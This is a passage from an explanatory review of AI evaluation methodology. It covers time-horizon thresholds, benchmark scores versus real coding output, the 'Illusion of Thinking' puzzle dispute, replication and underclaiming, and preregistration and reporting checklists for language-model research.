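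The probability is 0.8 at the 80% horizon, so the exponent must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives t = h / 2^(1.39/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.70. At a threshold of 99%, the same curve would give a horizon of under 40 seconds, although that extrapolates far from most of the data.

The same results therefore give a time horizon of an hour at the 50% threshold and a quarter of an hour at the 80% threshold. The 50% horizon is easier to estimate precisely, but the 80% horizon is closer to what someone needs if they can't check the work. The threshold matters less for the trend, because both horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

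The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and switched evaluation software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by roughly half, and the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, though neither model had changed. METR's older set contained few tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and a fitted curve is least certain where there are few tasks.

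### Higher scores and merged work

Agent benchmarks are supposed to predict how much useful work a model can do. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested this using a 19-day interruption in access to Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, three days after the model came out. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

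Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers propose changes as pull requests, which are then merged into the project or rejected. Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days and compared the Fable users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The comparison used a difference-in-differences model, which subtracts the control group's change from the Fable users' change over the same period. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the ban.

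Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, where the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

Hua suggests that benchmark tasks differ from real work. Most come from problems already solved in public projects, and existing tests check the answers. Real requests are often vague, and the code has to match the project's style and satisfy whoever approves it.

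Another explanation in the study is that the merge rate had little room to improve. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within seven days, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from another account. Developers who merge their own code are usually satisfied with it, but they may have been just as satisfied after spending longer fixing the weaker model's work.

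Developers also used Fable 5 in only some of their pull requests, 82.3% before the ban and just 26.9% after access returned. Hua's estimate of the effect on a pull request that used Fable 5 is 2.7 points, and the interval extends to 8.0, so it includes the largest possible improvement. The study is therefore good evidence that a higher benchmark score did not visibly raise the merge rate, but weaker evidence for the claim in its title.

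Hua reports how the result depends on the analysis. Across other weightings and definitions, the effect of access to Fable 5 ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. One version was significant, at +3.6, and a researcher who wanted to show that Fable 5 helped could have published only that one. For the upgrades, a comparison within the same developer and project gave a significant fall of 1.2 points.

### Publishing the setup and rerunning the test

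Developers can make an agent's score much easier to interpret by publishing the complete setup with it, including the instructions, tools, memory rules, resource limits and number of attempts. They should also publish the cost. Without it, readers of GPT-6 Astra's results would not know that its best score in the adapted harness cost less to achieve than its best score in the standard one.

Logs show how the agent reached its score. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and released its analysis package. Following ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's researchers found the memory problem by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts.

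Evaluators also have to choose how to analyse logs, especially when the logs are too long for people to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which an agent and its helpers produced 13 million tokens while researching a machine learning problem. Evaluators often use another model to label what happened in a run, and they must choose that model, its instructions, and whether it labels single actions or longer stretches. Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built software that records these choices and links each label to the place in the log it describes. They warn that labelling models can agree with each other and still be wrong, so someone has to check a sample of the labels against expert judgement.

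Testers can also run each model in both a common harness and the best one available for that model, as ARC Prize now does. Its policy is to label each score with its harness, and others need to keep those labels when they copy the scores into a single column. Other evaluations could also report results under more than one setting. METR's 50% and 80% horizons should be reported together, and a coding benchmark could report scores under both a tight and a generous memory limit.

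Finally, outsiders should be able to rerun the test. ARC Prize provides open-source code that lets anyone with access to a model run it on the games and generate a scorecard and replays. Outsiders can check results on the public games this way, but they can't check the official scores, which come from semi-private games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished so that developers can't train on them. Reruns are also expensive. The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $360,000 in total, so most independent researchers could afford to repeat only a few games.

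## The Illusion of Thinking: choices that understate ability

ARC Prize's standard harness made models look weaker at puzzle games than they were in ordinary use. Choices like this can also make a fixable failure look like a fundamental limit. In June 2025, six Apple researchers claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* to have found such a limit in reasoning models, which write out long private reasoning before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They reported that the models' accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle exceeded a certain size. Critics replied the same month that the test had caused many of the failures.

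### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted mathematics benchmarks because the questions may leak into training data and their difficulty is hard to control. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution at size N |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
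| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own agent is there | Roughly proportional to N |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

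"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which does not reason before answering. It also tested other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program extracted the moves from each answer and played them out. The model got credit only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position, though the solution did not have to be the shortest.

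On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size where the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They still failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle when given the algorithm for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

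### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs, but that boat can take at most five pairs across without breaking the rules, and some puzzles had more. A model that correctly answered that such a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero, the same as a model that gave an incoherent answer.

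Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable but went too far in writing that models had scored zero for recognising this. The reply gives no example of a model doing so. The unsolvable puzzles also cannot explain the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and its answers typically went wrong after about four moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with a four-seat boat and as many as 100 pairs, but had the most trouble with a three-seat boat and four or five pairs.

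The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this takes N pairs across in 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs, and no actor ever leaves their agent. A three-seat boat allows no such routine, so a puzzle with five pairs can be much harder than one with 100. (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that three seats and more than five pairs would be easier again because there are more solutions, but by their own rule there are none.)

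Gemini also had little difficulty with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, including the puzzle that Claude had failed. Part of the improvement therefore came from testing a different model, not from removing the impossible puzzles.

### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but the solution's length roughly doubles with each added disc. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if each move independently had a 99.9% chance of being right.

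| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

No model could have listed the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 or more discs within the limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper, limiting the Tower of Hanoi to 12 discs and River Crossing to five pairs.

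But most of the models collapsed before nine discs, where the full list takes about 5,100 tokens, less than a tenth of the limit. Lawsen's reply originally explained this with a different calculation. It assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step, which would have exhausted the limit at six or seven discs. Readers objected that models did not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation along with a mistake about the number of tokens per move. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but says that a human reader of the draft had suggested the wrong assumption.)

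The corrected reply still attributes the failures to the length of the answers, now on the grounds that models stop early on purpose. Its evidence is an output posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Some failures may have happened this way. However, Shojaee and colleagues recorded where each answer first went wrong, and with ten discs Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100. A model that had only stopped early would have left an unfinished list of correct moves. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens and found that no answer reached the limit, so it also concluded that tokens were not the main constraint.

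The scoring rule better explains part of the collapse. One wrong move earns a zero, so the chance of a fully correct answer falls as the number of moves grows, as it does with exact match on long sums. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would usually solve eight discs and almost always fail at 12, even if it reasoned the same way on both. Shojaee and colleagues argue against a constant error rate because models sometimes failed before move 50 with 15 discs but got past move 100 with eight. Chance alone would produce some cases like that, so testing their argument requires the whole distribution of first errors at each size.

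### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen gives no accuracy figures and acknowledges running too few trials for a reliable estimate.

Writing this program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised the answer. Their success is also compatible with the Apple result, because Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm and still saw them fail. Neither side's evidence suggests that models failed because they did not know the method. The program shows that a model can state the method, while the list of moves shows whether it can carry out the method hundreds of times without a slip. Someone who needs the puzzle solved would ask for the program, but the list is more relevant to long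 tasks that a model has to work through itself.

Lawsen's objection to the Blocks World instructions is also correct. The prompt required the minimum number of moves, but the scoring program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort on shortening its solution, which didn't affect its score. The Checker Jumping prompt had the same mismatch. Nobody has measured how many failures this caused.

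One reasoning trace in the Apple paper suggests another problem with the prompts. A model solved the Tower of Hanoi with two discs, then repeatedly rechecked its correct answer. It had noticed what looked like a typo in the goal, which seemed to leave out the larger disc. "The Illusion of Thinking" labels six of these checks as repetitions of the same solution, an example of what it calls overthinking, but rechecking was reasonable if the prompt really was garbled.

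### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, which supports part of the original finding.

The design made each answer shorter, but it may also have made the task harder. Each request began in the middle of the puzzle without the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out again how far it had got. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did even worse. They struggled with four or more discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Success therefore depended on how the researchers divided the work as well as on the number of discs.

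Two studies from 2026 reached different results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested models ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. It still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi when the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by contrast, found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at Blocks World problems. The model's reasoning grew steadily longer as plans became more complex, whereas the models in the Apple study had begun to write less. Gemini 3 Pro also did well on a disguised version of the puzzle, so memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for its success.

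*LEAD* (2026) could help explain such differences. It gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then compares writing the whole solution at once with making one move per request. Models must also write the position after every move, so the researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the discs.

All three studies appeared by April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, so they cannot show where today's best models would fail, or whether they would fail at all at the puzzle sizes tested in 2025. Successors to those models have since scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in adapted harnesses.

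### How a replication can miss an effect

Psychologists have had a similar argument about failed replications, which are repeated experiments that do not reproduce the original effect. Since 2011, critics had mostly worried about researchers who search for a significant result. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argued that people who repeat experiments have just as many choices, and that overturning a well-known finding brings them more attention than confirming it.

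Their example was one of Bryan's own findings. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues had reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey just before an election asked them about "being a voter" instead of "voting". A team led by Gerber tested this twice and reported no effect either time. The first test took place before primary elections, many of them uncontested. The second involved 3,078 people before the 2015 elections for three state governors and the mayor of Houston. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from this second test.

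Gerber's team had used 120 control variables, including whether people had voted in each of 15 earlier elections. Many of these overlapped so much that the software dropped 25. With the remaining 95, the estimated effect depended heavily on 232 participants. Bryan and colleagues instead ran a specification-curve analysis, a form of multiverse analysis that orders the results of all reasonable models by size. Their models differed in which control variables and survey days they included.

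| Models included | Number of models | Significant at p < 0.05 (one-tailed) | Median increase in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bryan and colleagues considered reasonable | 270 | 137 (51%) | 3.6 points |
| The same plus models with the replicators' choices | 1,200 | 507 (42%) | 2.9 points |
| From the 1,200, only people surveyed one or two days before the election | 218 | 216 (99%) | 4.2 points |

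These models all use the same participants, so their 137 significant results are not independent. To allow for this, Bryan and colleagues randomly reassigned the two survey wordings among participants 10,000 times and ran all 270 models on each shuffled dataset. Only 3.1% of the shuffled datasets gave at least 137 significant results. In the last row of the table, the only two models without a significant effect were those with the replicators' exact set of control variables.

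Bryan and colleagues admit that they are not impartial, and their result also depends on their choices. They used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an increase in turnout. That is defensible because the original study had predicted an increase, but it halves the p-value. The simplest comparison, among people surveyed the day before the election, gives p = 0.036 with a one-tailed test and 0.072 with the usual two-tailed one. They also chose the days in the last row after another analysis of the same data had indicated that the effect was concentrated on them, so the 99% is weaker evidence than it looks.

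The reanalysis doesn't settle whether the wording raises turnout, but it shows that a large sample and several reported checks did not keep an unusual choice of controls from affecting the replication's result. Similarly, running more attempts at an impossible River Crossing puzzle would not have made the Apple result more informative.

### The harm in underclaiming

Researchers have often overstated what their language systems can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that the reaction against this hype had led researchers to describe the best systems as less capable than they are.

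In one of Bowman's examples, a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, text added to reading-comprehension questions fooled many leading systems but not people. The best system they tested fell from 81 points to 39 on one altered test set and 50 on another. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 on the original questions and 69 and 77 on the altered ones, roughly halving the error rate on the altered sets. Yet a prize-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

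The newer model still lost 20 points on the harder set, so the weakness remained. The mistake was to assume that it was as severe as before. Bowman found a similar delay in ten analyses of language models chosen at random from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model that researchers could have analysed in almost the same way scored 96%.

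Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming does harm. Companies that see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers also need to know what systems can do now to prepare for more capable ones. Bowman offers case studies but doesn't estimate how common underclaiming is, and accepts that hype remains a serious problem. Avoiding both overclaiming and underclaiming matters, whichever is more common.

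Unequal treatment of people and models can also lead researchers to understate what models can do. Earlier researchers had tested both on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the cat near the trees watches are asleep", where each verb must agree with the right noun. Only the people had received training on the task. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen gave a large language model a short prompt with examples in place of that training. The model did much better and outperformed the people in the earlier work. Some of the supposed difference between people and models had come from the instructions they were given.

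### What a claim of failure needs

Repeated success on new problems is good evidence that a model has an ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt or a larger budget. Researchers who report that models cannot do something therefore need to rule out such explanations.

Researchers can start by checking that every problem has a solution. River Crossing with six pairs involves 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which gives 2^13 or 8,192 arrangements. A computer can search all of them almost instantly. If researchers include impossible puzzles on purpose, they have to accept "impossible" as the correct answer.

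Researchers should also calculate how long a correct answer will be and set the token limit well above that, leaving room for the model to reason. They should report separately the answers that hit the limit, those the model left unfinished, and those with a wrong move. All three scored zero in the Apple study, although they suggest different problems.

The instructions should match the scoring criteria, and any comparison with people should give people and models the same examples, practice and tools. Shojaee and colleagues reported no human results on their puzzles. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves. Without a human comparison, a failure on that task is weak evidence that models lack an ability people have.

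Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Shojaee and colleagues named their models and had a good reason for using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning they could read. These models were still fairly recent in June 2025, but anyone who cites the results in late 2026 as a limit of current models repeats the error Bowman described. Rerunning the puzzles would be better and needs little human work, because a program does the scoring.

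Researchers should let models answer in several formats, such as a full list of moves, a program that prints the list, and a few moves at a time. A model that can write the program but not the list has trouble with long execution, and researchers can report that without claiming that it doesn't understand the puzzle. If a model fails in every format when the puzzles are solvable and it has enough tokens, the case for a broader limit is much stronger.

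## Preregistration and reporting checklists

Researchers who test a model with several answer formats can decide which format to emphasise after they see the scores. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having them publish a dated plan before they can know the results. It has become common in psychology and medicine, but it gives less protection in language model research because anyone can test a public model in secret before filing a plan.

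### Why an ordinary plan binds weakly

An evaluator can test a released model in an afternoon before registering a plan, whereas a psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants cannot know what they will do. The evaluator could try twenty prompts on a benchmark and then file a plan that specifies the best one. The date on the plan would be genuine and the evaluator would follow the plan exactly, but the score would have the same selection bias as if there had been no plan.

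Public datasets make preregistration difficult because researchers may have seen the data before they register a hypothesis. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. In one example, Hippocrates examines all his patients, registers the hypothesis that fits them, and then tests it on the same patients. Registering before anyone collects the data would prevent this, but each dataset could then support only one preregistered study, and few NLP papers introduce new datasets. The more optimistic philosopher replies that a rule that led researchers to build more test sets would be welcome.

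### An early proposal and two workshops

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. They drew up questions for researchers to answer in advance. For an experiment, researchers would state their hypotheses and parameter settings, and how they will split the data and analyse the results. For an error analysis, they would state which errors they expect and how they will sample the outputs.

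Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommended registered reports, in which reviewers judge a plan before the experiment and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is. This removes the incentive to find a positive result, which remains if researchers only register a dated plan. They acknowledged that a dishonest researcher could register several plans, or register a study after running it.

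Machine learning researchers tried a similar system at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the argument and the design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers, and dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists three. Only one of the 26 titles mentions language models. The 2023 dialogue states incorrectly that the workshops had apparently produced no publications. It also states that they had not changed practice, which is consistent with the drop from 23 papers to three.

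### When a language model does the measuring

Many social scientists now use language models to measure things in text. They might have a model label thousands of political speeches as left-wing or right-wing, then test whether the labels differ between parties. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

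Write φ for one choice of model, prompt and settings, and let L(φ) be 1 if the conclusion is wrong and 0 if it is right. Baumann and colleagues define two quantities:

risk = average of L(φ) over all reasonable choices

feasibility = 1 if at least one reasonable choice gives the particular wrong conclusion that someone wants, and 0 otherwise

A researcher who picked one reasonable setting without looking at the result had about a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion with the strongest models in the study, and a 50% risk with the smallest. These errors were more often missed effects than false positives. A researcher who kept trying different models and prompts could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, hide 98.1% of the true effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects.

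Trying several evaluation settings can turn a moderate risk of a false positive into a near certainty. If each setting had an independent 30% chance of giving a false positive, trying eight would produce at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8).

Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in the errors, so better prompts would not have helped much. Human labels helped more. Researchers who used only 100 human labels got false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% for those who combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but some raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

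Dallas Card, who led the 2020 study of statistical power in NLP, objects in the blog post *Language Model Hacking* that this design treats human labels as the truth. A strong model may label more accurately than the students or crowdworkers who did the original work, in which case some of the model's apparent errors are human errors. This matters most for missed effects, because an effect that appears only with human labels may not be real. Card also points out that Baumann and colleagues generated many of the hypotheses automatically, for instance by splitting texts by length, and that length can itself influence a model's labels. They included random splits, where no true difference exists, but Card thinks they should have used these more.

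These criticisms weaken the 31% figure but not the evidence that researchers have a great deal of freedom. If two defensible settings lead to opposite conclusions, at least one conclusion is wrong, regardless of whose labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the model settings and reporting every combination tried. But preregistering settings for a public model has the weakness described above, because researchers may already know which settings work.

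### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts and settings on current models, with as many trials as necessary.
2. File a dated plan that fixes the prompts, settings, analysis and treatment of invalid answers, and defines which future models are eligible.
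3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the plan on the first such model and report the result.

Researchers cannot have tuned their prompts to a model that was unavailable when they filed the plan, unless they had early access. The plan has to define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition, or the choice of model becomes another degree of freedom. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a company launches a new family or the model gives too many invalid answers.

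They tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers, which avoids Card's objection about human labels. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. They took the true share of AI reviews to be 0% because public chatbots did not yet exist. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Calories were lower on the second day in about half the pairs. An unscrupulous researcher could pretend that a diet programme had started between the two days, and would want the model to choose the second day more often.

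Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on each task. Six used different prompts, which were a plain prompt, one that asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, one with detailed instructions, one that hinted at the desired answer, one with worked examples, and one that described the diet programme or AI detector as promising. Two more used the plain prompt with a low top-p or a high temperature, and the last three presented ten items at once. A manipulation counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

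They ran these configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in order of release. Whenever a manipulation succeeded on one model, they checked whether it also succeeded on the next model with usable answers:

mitigation rate = successes that failed on the next model / all successes followed by another model

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which at least one configuration succeeded | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
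| Successes that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Chance of success on the next model after a success | 26% | 27% |
| Chance of success on the next model after a failure | 10% | 24% |

The mitigation rates are from Thomas and colleagues. The first and last rows come from counting the scores they published for each model and configuration.

They also followed their own protocol, filing a plan on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. On GPT 5.4, the latest earlier model, one manipulation had succeeded on the reviews and six on the diaries. Of these seven, only the high temperature setting on the diaries also succeeded on Grok 4.20.

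Seven cases give a wide 95% interval, from about 49% to 97%, and they all come from the same pair of models. The plan also left open whether to use GPT 5.4, which had appeared shortly before the filing date and was not on the plan's list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues write that adding it later did not affect the confirmatory analysis, yet all seven successes came from it. Still, this choice did not make the protocol look better, because starting from GPT 5.3 would have produced five successes, all of which would have failed on Grok 4.20.

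### How much protection the protocol gives

Many of the manipulations behind the 73% mitigation rate may have succeeded on the old model only by chance. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so its successes would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% in the study. The last two rows of the table also suggest chance successes, especially on the diaries, where a manipulation that had just succeeded was hardly more likely to succeed on the next model than one that had just failed. On the reviews it was more than twice as likely, so some of those manipulations probably had a real effect.

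The noise was large enough to change whether some models reached 53%. The plain prompt and the low top-p version have the same wording and both use a temperature of zero, at which top-p should make no difference. Yet for four of the 18 models with usable diary results, only one of the two configurations reached 53%.

Worked examples were a more persistent manipulation. They succeeded eight times on the diaries, and five of those successes carried over. A researcher who knew this could register the prompt most likely to keep working. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, choosing either the configuration that scored highest on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. The mitigation rate was still at least 60%, or at least 50% when the researcher accepted models from only one company, though the single-company samples were small.

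Most of the benefit of preregistration comes from ending the search for a configuration that works. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations on each new model would have found a successful one for the diaries on 15 of 18 models, while a researcher who had to commit to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration helps much less, since four of the six models released after the plan was filed still had at least one successful configuration.

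The fixed thresholds are the study's main weakness. With 100 pairs, the diary result would be statistically significant only at 59% or more, and just two of the 44 successes reached that level. Neither reached it again on the next model, but two cases are too few to show how well the protocol prevents significant false findings. Thomas and colleagues chose 53% to detect small shifts, and used a threshold for the reviews because an ordinary p-value does not work when the true value is exactly zero. Their evidence also covers only two tasks, both with two possible answers.

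The protocol's other drawbacks are small. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and tests on the next model confirmed these effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model. Someone who filed a plan on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible release. A researcher could still file many plans in private and reveal only the successful one, but the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework makes private plans public after a set period.

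### Applying the idea to a claim about ability

Thomas and colleagues used models to study reviews and diets. A capability evaluation measures the model itself, so testing a later model does not repeat the original measurement. If one model fails a puzzle and its successor solves it, the first test may have been faulty or the successor may be better.

The protocol works best for claims about methods. Suppose a researcher claims that adding worked examples to a prompt raises accuracy in mathematics by five points. The researcher can register the prompts with and without the examples, the questions and the number of answers per question, then run both prompts on the next eligible model. A general improvement in models would raise both scores, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

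The plan also has to include enough questions. If exactly one of the two prompts gives a correct answer on 20% of questions, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain at the usual 5% level is

n ≈ 2.8² × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 620

A plan built on the 30 questions of a single year's two AIME exams would bind the researcher but reveal very little.

Researchers can also register a claim that reasoning models in general fail beyond some level of difficulty, as Apple's researchers argued about the Tower of Hanoi. The next model is a fair test of this claim because it covers models that nobody has tried. If the new model succeeds, the general claim is false, although the original models may still have had the weakness.

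Preregistering a claim about one particular model requires new questions rather than a new model. An evaluator could register the harness, settings and number of runs before the next AIME exam takes place. Because developers can test their own models for months before release, their claims would also require an outside organisation to keep the questions secret or run the test itself.

The plan must also deal with settings that don't suit the new model. Thomas and colleagues excluded Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it gave no usable results on either of their tasks. In a capability test, an unsuitable harness can produce a low score that looks like a lack of ability. The plan could therefore allow the new model and the baseline the same fixed number of adjustments, made on practice questions before anyone sees the test questions.

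### What developers disclosed about chemical and biological tests

Reporting checklists set out the choices that researchers should disclose after an evaluation. STREAM, a checklist published in 2025, lists what readers need to know about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares STREAM with the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who made the comparison, had all helped write the checklist.

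Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests did worse than this combined record:

| Report | Test with the most criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI's comparison of o3 with the earlier o1 on a virology troubleshooting test shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. Both models scored 59%, which suggested no progress, but OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single answer. On the version that the test's makers recommend, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison. The recommended method came out only after OpenAI's report,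 so the company could not have cited it.

Google's report gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. That comparison is also flawed, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

None of the three reports provided an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Stating what results would change the conclusion is the closest of these to preregistration. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how the results would combine to indicate a higher risk. Developers may have security or commercial reasons for withholding some details. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers redact sensitive parts of an example question and let an independent organisation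 check the full elicitation procedure.

### A checklist for evaluation in general

Academic conferences already require authors to complete checklists. Dhar and colleagues compared two of these with the 22 concerns they found in four decades of papers on evaluation. The checklist from ACL, the main organisation for NLP research, covers eight of them, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six. Neither has a specific question about construct validity, the fairness of baselines or the use of leaderboards.

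Dhar and colleagues therefore wrote a checklist with one question for each concern. The questions include what evidence shows that a task measures the intended ability, how the authors justified their sample size, and how robust a ranking is to other evaluation choices. Authors mark each item as addressed, open or not applicable, give a reason, and cite evidence where possible. The "open" option lets them admit a gap without claiming that the question is irrelevant. Nobody has validated the checklist as a measure of quality, and Dhar and colleagues do not combine the answers into a score.

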